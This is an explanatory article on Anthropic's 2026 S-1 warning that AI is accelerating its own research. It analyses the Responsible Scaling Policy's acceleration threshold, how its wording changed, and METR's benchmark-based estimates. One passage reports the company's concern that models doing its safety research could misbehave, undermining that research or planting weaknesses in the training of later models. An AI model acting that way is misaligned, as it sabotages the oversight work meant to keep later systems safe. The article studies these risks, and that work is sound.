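# Anthropic's November 2026 warning that AI progress may dramatically accelerate

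## What Anthropic said and where

Anthropic is an American company that builds the Claude AI models. On 2 November 2026, as it prepared to sell shares to the public for the first time, it warned in a document for prospective buyers that its internal estimates and expectations for future models "indicate that we may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (the acceleration threshold). Roughly, a company meets this definition when its models improve as much in one year as they used to in two, and AI plausibly accounts for a good part of the gain. Eight days later, Anthropic amended the document again to say that it had met the threshold.

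The worry behind the warning is a feedback loop. AI companies use their models to write code and run experiments, and the results go into the next models. If those models are better at the same work, their successors arrive sooner. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion." Anthropic's November warning was about a doubling inside one company, not an intelligence explosion. The main dispute is over how far apart the two are.

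### The sentence and what stands around it

Anthropic placed the sentence among the risk factors, where a company lists what could go wrong for its shareholders. Rijo (2026) quoted it within a day in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, alongside the amendment's other changes. The first version of the filing, dated 26 October, had accounts only up to the end of June. The amendment mainly added third-quarter figures: revenue of $17.0 billion, an operating loss of $567 million, and a total of about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure. The share price was still blank. A reader focused on the finances could easily have missed the new sentence about a safety policy.

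The computing bill is relevant to the warning because a company can also speed up its progress by buying more computers. Anthropic blamed its quarterly loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, along with $2.0 billion of charges for a donation-matching programme. The words "attributable to AI" exclude a doubling that came only from more machines or more staff.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions of the text near the sentence, which also changed. On 26 October Anthropic cautioned that it might fail to notice a significant acceleration in its development "until after it has occurred". On 2 November it added that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until afterwards. That admission affects how far to trust the rest, since Anthropic itself judges whether it has crossed the threshold and had already been late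 at least once. An ordinary reason for the delay is that benchmark scores measure finished models, so by the time a run of scores shows a faster trend, the research that caused it is months old.

The 10 November version replaced "may imminently meet" with a statement that Anthropic had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, and explicitly not on what it had observed from current ones. It deleted an earlier statement that none of its current models had exceeded the threshold. It also qualified its finding, writing "We continue to assess the underlying data" and that it was still "evaluating the implications". It did not specify which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected from them and when.

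One day earlier, Anthropic had published the system card (the technical and safety document that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it wrote that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Still, someone who read only the system card would have gotten nearly the opposite impression. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page of its determination that it had crossed the threshold, so for the moment the place to learn of it was the second amendment to the company's share offering.

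### What an S-1 is, and what a wrong one can cost

The document is an S-1, the form that a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells stock to the public. Most of it is the prospectus, which is given to buyers and describes the business and the offer. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, traces the prospectus back to the railway manias, and its purpose is still to let investors find out beforehand how they might lose their money. US rules therefore require companies to discuss whatever makes the investment risky.

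Anthropic's discussion of risk factors takes up about 94 of the S-1's roughly 300 pages, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Much of it covers competition, regulation and the economy, as such lists usually do, but some of it has few precedents. In October the company had already written that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that a disaster could exceed what the entire insurance industry is able to cover. It also wrote that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", and that models that misbehaved in that role could undermine the research or plant weaknesses in the training of later models. Anthropic added the sentence about acceleration to a list that already included the use of AI in its own research as a danger.

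The law gives companies good reason to list too much. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of the shares sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained an untrue statement about something important to investors or left out a fact needed to keep the rest from misleading them. Buyers don't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone. Directors and banks, but not the company itself, can defend themselves by proving that they took reasonable care. Damages may not exceed the offering price, so the theoretical ceiling here is about $81.3 billion, the record sum that CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* gives for the offering. Actual settlements are a small fraction of such ceilings. In 1995 Congress gave listed companies some protection for forecasts that turn out wrong, but it excluded initial public offerings.

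A company can also mislead by describing something that has already happened as only possible. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors proceed with a suit against Alphabet, Google's parent company, on that ground. Anthropic's first change of wording, from warning that it might miss an acceleration to admitting that it had missed one, looks like the kind of correction this rule encourages. So does the change from "may imminently meet" to "have met".

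The legal setting makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented its internal estimates, but it is much weaker evidence that the estimates are right. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". A risk factor worded with "may" also protects the company at little legal risk, because shareholders seldom have a case over a danger that did not occur.

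### The company, its policy and its evaluator

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the public purpose in its charter, which is the responsible development of advanced AI. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its S-1. The public version followed on 26 October, and trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November. The shares opened at $111.50 against an offer price of $83 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), and the market briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. Both amendments were public by then, so first-day buyers could have read that Anthropic believed it had met the threshold.

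The threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the dangers the company watches for in its models and what it plans to do when they appear. Anthropic calls the policy a voluntary framework. It released the first version in September 2023, and version 3.4, in force at the time of the filings, took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic wrote the definition it now says it has met and can change it, as it did recently. Its *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic account of the risks of its models, lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes since the previous report.

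METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models and their risks. On 5 November, three days after the first amendment, it published an assessment made with access to Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company's recent progress was about twice as fast as before. The assessment is the closest thing to an outside check on the warning, but it isn't fully independent. Salvaggio, who is sceptical of the whole idea, notes that Anthropic commissioned it, that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors, and that Anthropic blacked out the evidence METR had found most useful.

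### How Mowshowitz presented it

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, put the sentence at the top of his 5 November issue, *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026), under the words "Anthropic is warning us." In a brief comment, he called it "a highly scary sentence to have a company put in its S-1" and added, "This could happen." He was glad the reaction had been relatively quiet, guessed that the election had kept people busy, and did not expect the quiet to last.

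Mowshowitz, not Anthropic, wrote the issue's subtitle, "Progress May Dramatically Accelerate". The subtitle could refer to anybody's progress, while Anthropic wrote about its own. The subtitle is also a forecast, while Anthropic wrote about meeting a definition, which a company can do through a speed-up that has already happened. Mowshowitz began his quotation at "we may imminently meet", leaving out that the judgement rested on internal estimates and expectations for future models, the source of most of the uncertainty. His table of contents summarised the matter as "Anthropic might soon accelerate AI R&D". That understates the case, because what Anthropic had called imminent on 2 November was the doubling, and its filing, as Zinner quotes it, said that its use of AI "has already been accelerating our research and development".

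A week earlier, Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" in its original filing and trying to sound as much like a normal business as it could. Nolan, who covered the same filing for *Fortune*, thought its risk disclosures were perhaps the wildest any company had made while going public. Mowshowitz also interpreted the core business plan as "closing the loop", by which he meant recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. By his account, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this.

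If he is right about the plan, the event that Anthropic lists as a risk factor in the November sentence is also a step toward what it is selling, and an investor might well take the warning as good news. Salvaggio makes the commercial point more sharply and counts the intelligence explosion among the promises of the AI boom. Anthropic's commercial interest is a fair reason to want evidence from outside the prospectus, but it isn't evidence that the estimate is wrong.

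Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, published the other prominent reading of the sentence on 6 November. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) slightly misquotes the threshold as progress "due to AI", where Anthropic has "attributable to AI". The filing's wording fits the policy better, since the policy requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. After reading METR's assessment beside the policy, Cotra went further than Anthropic had and concluded that the company had apparently crossed the threshold already. Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected, while Cotra had relied on what METR had measured.

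### Earlier warnings

Anthropic had been telling the public for most of the year that AI progress would speed up. In March 2026 it predicted "far more dramatic progress" within two years. It didn't say how that progress should be measured, so it would be hard to tell in 2028 whether the prediction had come true.

Anthropic gave a much fuller warning on 4 June, three days after the confidential draft went to the SEC, when it published the essay *When AI builds itself*. Fortune (2026) names its two authors as Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company. They divided the making of a frontier model into engineering (writing the code, running the machines, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). In engineering, they wrote, people now supply the goal and can leave the method to Claude. In research, they wrote,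 Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out an experiment that somebody else had specified, but was still well behind them at choosing what to work on.

Favaro and Clark gave the example of a routine upgrade that had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else, and Claude tested one setting after another until it had isolated a single obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. They argued that most AI progress is incremental, with people scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, so a model can speed it up a lot even if it isn't good at coming up with great ideas.

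Anthropic wrote that it had not reached recursive self-improvement, which was "not inevitable" but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". It also described a future in which the trend stalls because models lack judgement or because there are not enough chips or electricity, but thought this unlikely. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, Clark said more bluntly that "AI progress is going to speed up in coming years".

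The August Risk Report was the first of these warnings to use a defined measure, and by that measure AI progress had not yet dramatically accelerated. Anthropic wrote, as quoted by Zinner, that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. He returned to this argument in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

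The sentence of 2 November is shorter and drier than these statements, with no scenarios and no appeal to governments. But it names a specific threshold and says that Anthropic is close to it, whereas the March and June statements described only a tendency. In August Anthropic had placed itself below the same threshold, so its assessment against its own measure changed within three months. The new assessment appears in a document over which buyers of Anthropic's shares can sue the company. Unlike a prediction or an essay, the policy also attaches plans to this threshold, including closer recording of critical AI development work and monitoring for concerning behaviour by human and AI insiders.

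## What "dramatically accelerated progress" means in Anthropic's policy

The definition is in a table of danger thresholds near the front of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in a row headed "Automated R&D in key domains" (research and development). The row covers AI systems that could replace or greatly speed up large teams of top researchers in any field where fast progress might threaten international security. Anthropic's examples include energy, robotics and weapons. For now it tests only whether systems could do this in AI research, because current systems are probably strongest there and faster AI progress could bring on all the other dangers sooner.

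### The definition in force

Anthropic will consider the threshold crossed if it determines that either of two things is true. One is that its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at a cost within a factor of five. The other is that AI progress has undergone a "dramatic acceleration" and that automated AI research is a likely reason for it. The November filing was about the acceleration, which has two parts:

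- (a) "we observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", measured against two baselines, "the rate we'd expect" and "the fastest rate of extended progress" so far, both "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D";
- (b) it is "plausible that this doubling is substantially attributable" to automated "research and/or engineering", and not to extra staff, extra compute or "general productivity", so that the trend, if it continues, "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration".

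In a footnote, Anthropic explains that double the rate means "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years" of baseline progress. Anthropic gives the example of a developer that in a normal year triples its compute and makes its algorithms 3 times as efficient, for a 9-fold "effective scaleup". Yearly gains multiply, so two normal years would produce an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9), which a developer at double speed would reach in one year. In another footnote, Anthropic defines "extended progress" as lasting three model generations or more.

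Cotra summarizes the definition as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate, plausibly because of AI. This is fair but omits one of the two baselines and the closing words about further acceleration, which determine whether some cases meet the definition.

### What the phrases let in and leave out

Let *r* be the rate at which capabilities are improving, or at which Anthropic expects them to improve. Let *c* be the rate it would expect over the same period without much help from AI, and let *h* be the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations before AI helped much. Part (a) requires that *r* be at least 2*c* and at least 2*h*.

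Because of the words "observe or expect", a forecast is enough to meet the threshold. This makes sense because a company that waited for a full year of doubled progress would learn that it had crossed the threshold too late to prepare. The drawback is that the finding can rest on something nobody outside the company can check yet. Anthropic also gives no time horizon, so on a literal reading, a company that expects the pace of AI progress to double in 2030 has already crossed the threshold. Presumably Anthropic means the next generation or two of models.

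"Aggregate capabilities" excludes a leap in one skill, such as coding, while everything else improves at the usual pace. But Anthropic names no measure, and it isn't clear whose capabilities it means. The full-substitution test is about "our models", while the acceleration test is about AI progress in general. The choice of models could decide whether progress counts as dramatically accelerated. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models have lately improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate, but the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

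The baseline *h* prevents anyone from claiming a doubling by measuring from a bad year. Requiring three generations keeps one lucky release from setting an impossibly high standard. This requirement applies only to the baseline, so the doubled pace doesn't have to last for three generations.

It is also hard to find a recent period of progress "in the absence of significant AI contributions". METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If AI was already helping appreciably by the end of that period, METR's baseline is too fast for the policy's purposes, and the speed-up over progress without AI is larger than METR's figure.

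Part (b) is easier to satisfy. AI's role only has to be "plausible", not proven, and the policy sets no percentage for "substantially". Engineering counts as well as research, so a company could meet this part with models that write and debug code while people still come up with all the ideas. Compute doesn't count, even if the company paid for it with revenue from its AI products. A less clear case is a model that rewrites the training software so that the same chips do twice the work. The company has in effect gained compute, but the gain probably counts because it came from automated engineering.

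The closing words of part (b) narrow the definition further. Suppose AI finds a large but finite number of inefficiencies in a company's code, and the company fixes them all within a year. Progress might double for that year, but there would be little reason to expect it to speed up further, so the company would not have met the definition.

Taken literally, parts (a) and (b) overlap. If progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI, then AI is already responsible for half of it, so a separate test of attribution adds little. The overlap becomes a problem when AI is responsible for most but not all of a doubling.

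### How the wording changed

Anthropic first added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development in October 2024, and split it into two levels in March 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) includes both levels. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. It would reach the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", which the policy defined numerically.

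Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the compute used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, while better algorithms contributed another 2.8-fold a year and improvements made after the main training run another 3-fold. Multiplied together, these give about 35-fold a year, or 1,225-fold over two years, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. It would treat the threshold as crossed if it "observed or projected" a 1,000-fold increase within one year in the effective training compute of the world's most capable model.

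An outsider could have attempted this calculation, since Anthropic cited published estimates for two of the three factors and used its own informal guess for the third. But the numerical test included growth from any source. If algorithms and post-training had improved at their usual pace, a developer could have reached 1,000-fold growth without any help from AI by using about 120 times as much compute as the year before.

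On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but that it was increasingly hard to rule out that a model had done so, and that this required more subjective judgement than the company liked. Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped that level. The rewrite also changed the purpose of the thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had promised in the first policy to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

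Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) stated its acceleration test in a single sentence, about a model able to compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean either that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. Anthropic replied in April that it meant capabilities, and reworded the test in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026). It presented the edit mainly as a clarification, but the edit also changed the baseline from the 2018–2024 rate of progress to the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help.

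The new baseline caused a problem, which Anthropic corrected in July. If new ideas get harder to find, a company that used to gain 10 points a year on some index of capabilities might now gain only 5 without AI but still gain 10 with it. Under the April wording, that company would have crossed the threshold because 10 is twice 5, even though its models were improving no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because progress may simply continue at the same pace if AI's help keeps offsetting the slowdown from other causes. So it added the second baseline, the fastest rate it had sustained. It also changed the wording about even greater acceleration from "could lead" to "seems likely to lead", and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

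| Version | What must double | Compared with | AI's part in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Effective training compute of the world's most capable model | The average for 2018 to 2024, about 35-fold a year | None in the numerical test |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | "AI progress" | 2018 to 2024 | A model could bring the doubling about |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Aggregate AI capabilities | The rate expected without significant help from AI | Plausibly substantial, and "could lead" to more |
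| 3.4 (July 2026) | Aggregate AI capabilities | That rate, and the fastest sustained rate without such help | Plausibly substantial, and "seems likely to lead" to more |

Both of the July changes make the threshold harder to meet, so it would be unfair to accuse Anthropic of lowering it shortly before the November warning. The changes may even have delayed the warning. A more reasonable complaint is that outsiders mostly have to take Anthropic's word for the current baselines, which are what it has observed and what it would have expected. The 2025 version used a figure printed in the policy.

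### Full automation, self-improvement and productive staff

Full automation of research is the other way to cross the threshold, and a company can reach either one without the other. Models that handle most of the engineering might double the pace of progress while people still choose every experiment, so a company that watched only for the replacement of its staff could miss the doubling. Models that could replace the entire research staff might not double the pace if there weren't enough chips to run their experiments. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report, it objected that the company's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

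The threshold is more closely related to recursive self-improvement. Anthropic wrote in July that it is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", which explains why part (b) ends with the prospect of still greater acceleration. But the process is far from complete at its onset, when people may still be doing much of the work of building the next model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is alarmed about both the doubling and full recursive self-improvement but distinguishes them. He treats the doubling as already happening and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

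People most often confuse the threshold with the productivity of individual staff. If engineers said in a survey that they got twice as much done with Claude, that would not show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, or even that it was close. In the 9-fold example, if compute keeps growing 3-fold a year, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in one year to reach 81-fold. That is three normal years of improvement (3 × 3 × 3). Researchers also need machines to test their ideas on, so doubling their output doesn't double the flow of improvements. The people doing the work therefore have to speed up by much more than a factor of two before the pace of overall progress doubles.

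### Five invented cases

Suppose a company trains a model with far more compute than usual, and capabilities rise as much in one year as they normally would in two. The rate *r* is then twice *h*. But the company would have expected nearly the same jump without help from AI, so *c* has risen too, and *r* is well below 2*c*, which means the company hasn't crossed the threshold. If the new model then speeds up work on its successors, that later speed-up can count.

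Suppose a company gains 12 points a year for several generations, then 6 in a bad year, then 12 again. It could truthfully announce that its progress had doubled in a year, but to meet the policy's definition it would need to gain 24 points.

The third case is much harder. A company's best sustained rate was 10 points a year, and now it gains 20, with AI responsible for four fifths of the increase. This meets part (b), since four fifths is surely substantial. But without AI the company would be gaining 12 points a year, and 20 is less than twice 12, so the case fails part (a) if read literally. If AI's share of the increase stayed at four fifths, the company would need to gain nearly 27 points a year to pass.

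The real numbers look similar. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, which METR puts at roughly a doubling. I doubt that Anthropic wants the literal reading, because that would make it pointless to ask only for a "substantial" contribution from AI. But when Anthropic explained the July change, it described the comparison as being with a world without advanced AI tools. On Cotra's shorter version, which leaves out *c*, the company in this example has clearly crossed the threshold.

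In the fourth case, the pace of progress doubles only on tasks that a computer can grade, such as passing a set of software tests, and stays the same on everything else. If the gradable tasks make up half of "aggregate capabilities", the aggregate improves at 1.5 times the old rate, which is below the policy's threshold. But benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, so a company that measured its progress with an index of benchmarks would see a full doubling. METR limited its own estimate to well-specified tasks, and Lorica considers it unclear how well the findings apply to messier work. Using METR's doubling to show that the policy's threshold has been met therefore requires assuming that other abilities sped up as much.

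A company that has seen no doubling has still crossed the threshold if it has good reason to expect one from its next models, mostly because of AI. If the doubling doesn't happen, the company's forecast was wrong, but it applied the policy correctly at the time.

### What "may imminently meet" asserts

A company meets the definition as soon as it expects AI to double its rate of progress. So when Anthropic wrote in its 2 November filing that it "may imminently meet" the definition, it was saying that it did not yet expect a doubling firmly enough to commit itself, but might soon.

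The threshold also counts as met only when Anthropic decides that the conditions hold ("we determine", in the policy's words). The policy assigns judgement calls about its interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff. Cotra could conclude from METR's findings that the conditions held, but she couldn't make that determination for Anthropic. Until someone at the company did, "may imminently meet" accurately described the threshold's status under the policy, whether or not the conditions already held.

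The estimate had been close to the threshold since at least August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of that month's Risk Report with the private version that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic said only that it was below the threshold. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

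In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed what it called the company's "early warning threshold".

The two organisations may have disagreed very little about the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. The organisations seem to have applied different standards of proof. Under the policy, AI's role in the doubling only has to be plausible, but Anthropic has to "observe or expect" the doubling itself, which suggests better than even odds. A central estimate slightly below two fails that test, though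 it would easily pass a test of plausibility. Anthropic never specified how confident it had to be, so it could probably have announced the crossing in August, or waited until well after November, without breaking its policy.

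## How fast Anthropic's models are improving

Anthropic's policy requires progress at double the earlier rate but does not specify how to measure it. Most of the public evidence comes from an index that combines many test results into one score. On that index, Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast over the past year as before, but the figure depends a good deal on choices that competent analysts could disagree about.

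### One scale from many tests

A single benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them) is a poor measure of long-run progress. Weak models score near zero on a hard one and strong models score near 100% on an easy one, and at either end a much better model gets almost the same score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research group Epoch AI, gets around this by estimating how hard each benchmark is at the same time as how capable each model is. Every model gets one capability number, *C*. Every benchmark gets a difficulty, *D*, on the same scale, and a number *a* for how sharply it separates models near that difficulty. The expected score is then

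1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

which rises in an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A computer searches for the values that come closest to reproducing all the known scores at once.

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an *a* of 0.1, models with capabilities of 150, 160, 170 and 180 would score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Each model is 10 points more capable than the last, but the gains in benchmark score shrink from 23 percentage points to 15 and then to 7. The index corrects for this shrinkage. It also puts models that were never tested on the same benchmark on one scale, as long as other models link them. For example, a 2024 model and a 2026 model can be compared if a 2025 model was tested on an easy benchmark with the first and a hard benchmark with the second.

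The units of Epoch's scale are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% better. The units don't affect a claim like "twice as fast", because it compares the old and new rates of points gained per year, and stretching the scale would multiply both rates by the same factor.

It matters whether a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down, and the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that it does. The best reason to think it does is that the index matches another measure, METR's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) points out that a steady rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, so each point goes with about the same percentage increase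 in the length of task. But dprkay also raises the possibility that the index tends to produce straight lines because people design new benchmarks around current models and train new models with current benchmarks in mind. Such a bias would probably hide a change of pace more often than it created one.

Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, from both internal and public benchmarks, and includes models it hasn't released. AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Until late 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose at a nearly constant rate of about 15.5 points a year.

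### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Lorica says METR also studied staff surveys, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. METR therefore relied largely on scores that Anthropic had recorded for the most capable models.

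METR says it took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. METR also does not seem to have set out to find a doubling. Its team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project were just as surprised. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, write that less than three months earlier even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of AI speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November at under 4%. A result that surprises so many informed people should be checked carefully for errors, but it is less likely to be one the researchers wanted to find.

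METR dated each model by when Anthropic's staff got access to it rather than by its public release date. Release dates depend on safety testing and commercial timing, and Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model of the spring, from general release. Plotting models by release date can therefore make steady progress look like a pause followed by a sudden jump. A model can also start helping with research on its successors once staff have access to it.

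According to Brinsa, a majority of METR's team thought that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at roughly double their pace from March 2024 to October 2025. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate.

Later accounts gave the same number but described the finding less precisely. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago, which omits the restriction to well-specified tasks and replaces the 19-month baseline with a single point in time. Cotra described the baseline as the previous twelve months.

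The headline judgement rests partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, but METR could show the AECI result. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from METR of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about 23 months of progress at the earlier pace in one year, with a range of 18 to 34 months.

| METR's estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Months of earlier progress in one year |
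|---|---|---|
| AECI, central estimate | 1.9 | 23 |
| AECI, 95% interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 |
| AECI, across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 | 17 |
| Overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise | About 24, with 16 or 36 no surprise |

In other analyses, Anthropic's progress in one year ranges from 13 months' worth, which isn't dramatic, to nearly three years' worth. The estimate for all developers (1.4) lies just outside the confidence interval for Anthropic's models alone (1.5 to 2.8). That interval accounts only for noise in the data under one method of analysis, so it understates how unsure an outsider should be.

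### What moves the number

When two straight lines are fitted to a set of scores, the estimated speedup can depend heavily on where one line ends and the other begins. In its April system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic first placed the break at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and found that the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times. When it moved the break to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, the same scores gave a new pace of 67.4 points a year, more than four times the old one. The later break left so few models after it that one very good model determined the slope.

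By October there were more models to fit, so METR's estimate depends much less on any one of them. But a year is still short compared with a 19-month baseline, and there are few models.

The measured trend also depends on which models are included. Anthropic sells models in several sizes, from the small Haiku through Sonnet to the large Opus, and its Mythos models are larger still. Smaller models usually score lower than large ones of the same age. If a company releases several small models in a row, a trend line through all its models will flatten even if its best models are improving as fast as before. Counting only the best model at each date avoids this, but leaves even fewer data points.

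Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate more than any other choice METR has singled out. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations METR offered for the drop from 1.9 to 1.4. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, in which case part of its apparent speed-up isn't real. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores overstate their models' abilities and the figure for Anthropic alone may be the better guide to its progress. It isn't clear from the published numbers which explanation is right.

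Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up also rose over the autumn. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in late September, it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz. The estimate was about 1.7 in the card for a later Haiku model, and adding the most recent internal models brought it to METR's figure of 1.9. These estimates share an index and most of their data, so they are not three independent confirmations of a trend. They mainly show that the newest models scored above the trend line set by older ones.

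### One jump or a steeper slope

A sceptic's simplest explanation is that Anthropic built one unusually good model. Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, scored about 161 on the AECI. Opus 4.6 had scored about 153 two months earlier, and at the old pace that 8-point gain would have taken about six months. Opus 4.7 came nine days after Mythos Preview and scored on the old trend line. In the spring, a reasonable person could have concluded from these scores that Anthropic had trained a bigger model once and that the pace hadn't changed. Anthropic wrote in April that it did not know whether the new trend would continue.

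Mowshowitz always doubted this explanation but concedes that it was still a valid reading of the public models in November. He thinks the internal models rule it out. METR's graph includes several models that Anthropic has not released, with labels such as "Model 3" and "Model 4", and they continue upward from Mythos Preview too steeply to fit the old slope.

A rough calculation supports him. Suppose Anthropic had kept improving at 15.5 points a year, apart from a one-time gain of 5.5 points from Mythos Preview. It would have gained 12 points in the five months up to April, a pace of about 29 points a year. Over the full year to October, the one-time gain would be spread over more months, so the total would be only 21 points, or about 1.4 times the old pace. METR still found 1.9 times the old pace in October, half a year after Mythos Preview, so later models must have added to the lead.

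There may still have been a jump. To see what other patterns would fit, dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways: without trend lines, with only public models, with only Opus models, and with only the largest line of models at each date. dprkay had "a slight sense" that the original trend lines framed the data too strongly, but didn't suspect METR of bad faith.

In one version, dprkay allowed both a jump at Mythos and a new slope after it. This fits the scores quite well, with a slope 1.63 times the old one. Models take time to affect the research that leads to their successors, so dprkay also tried starting the new slope ten weeks after Anthropic's staff got an early version of Mythos Preview, which gave 1.69. Either way, Anthropic has recently been making about as much progress in a year as it used to make in 20 months, plus whatever it gained in the jump. The remaining disagreement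 is therefore over whether the new slope is closer to 1.6 or 1.9 times the old one. Few people who have seen the internal scores on the graph still argue that the slope hasn't changed.

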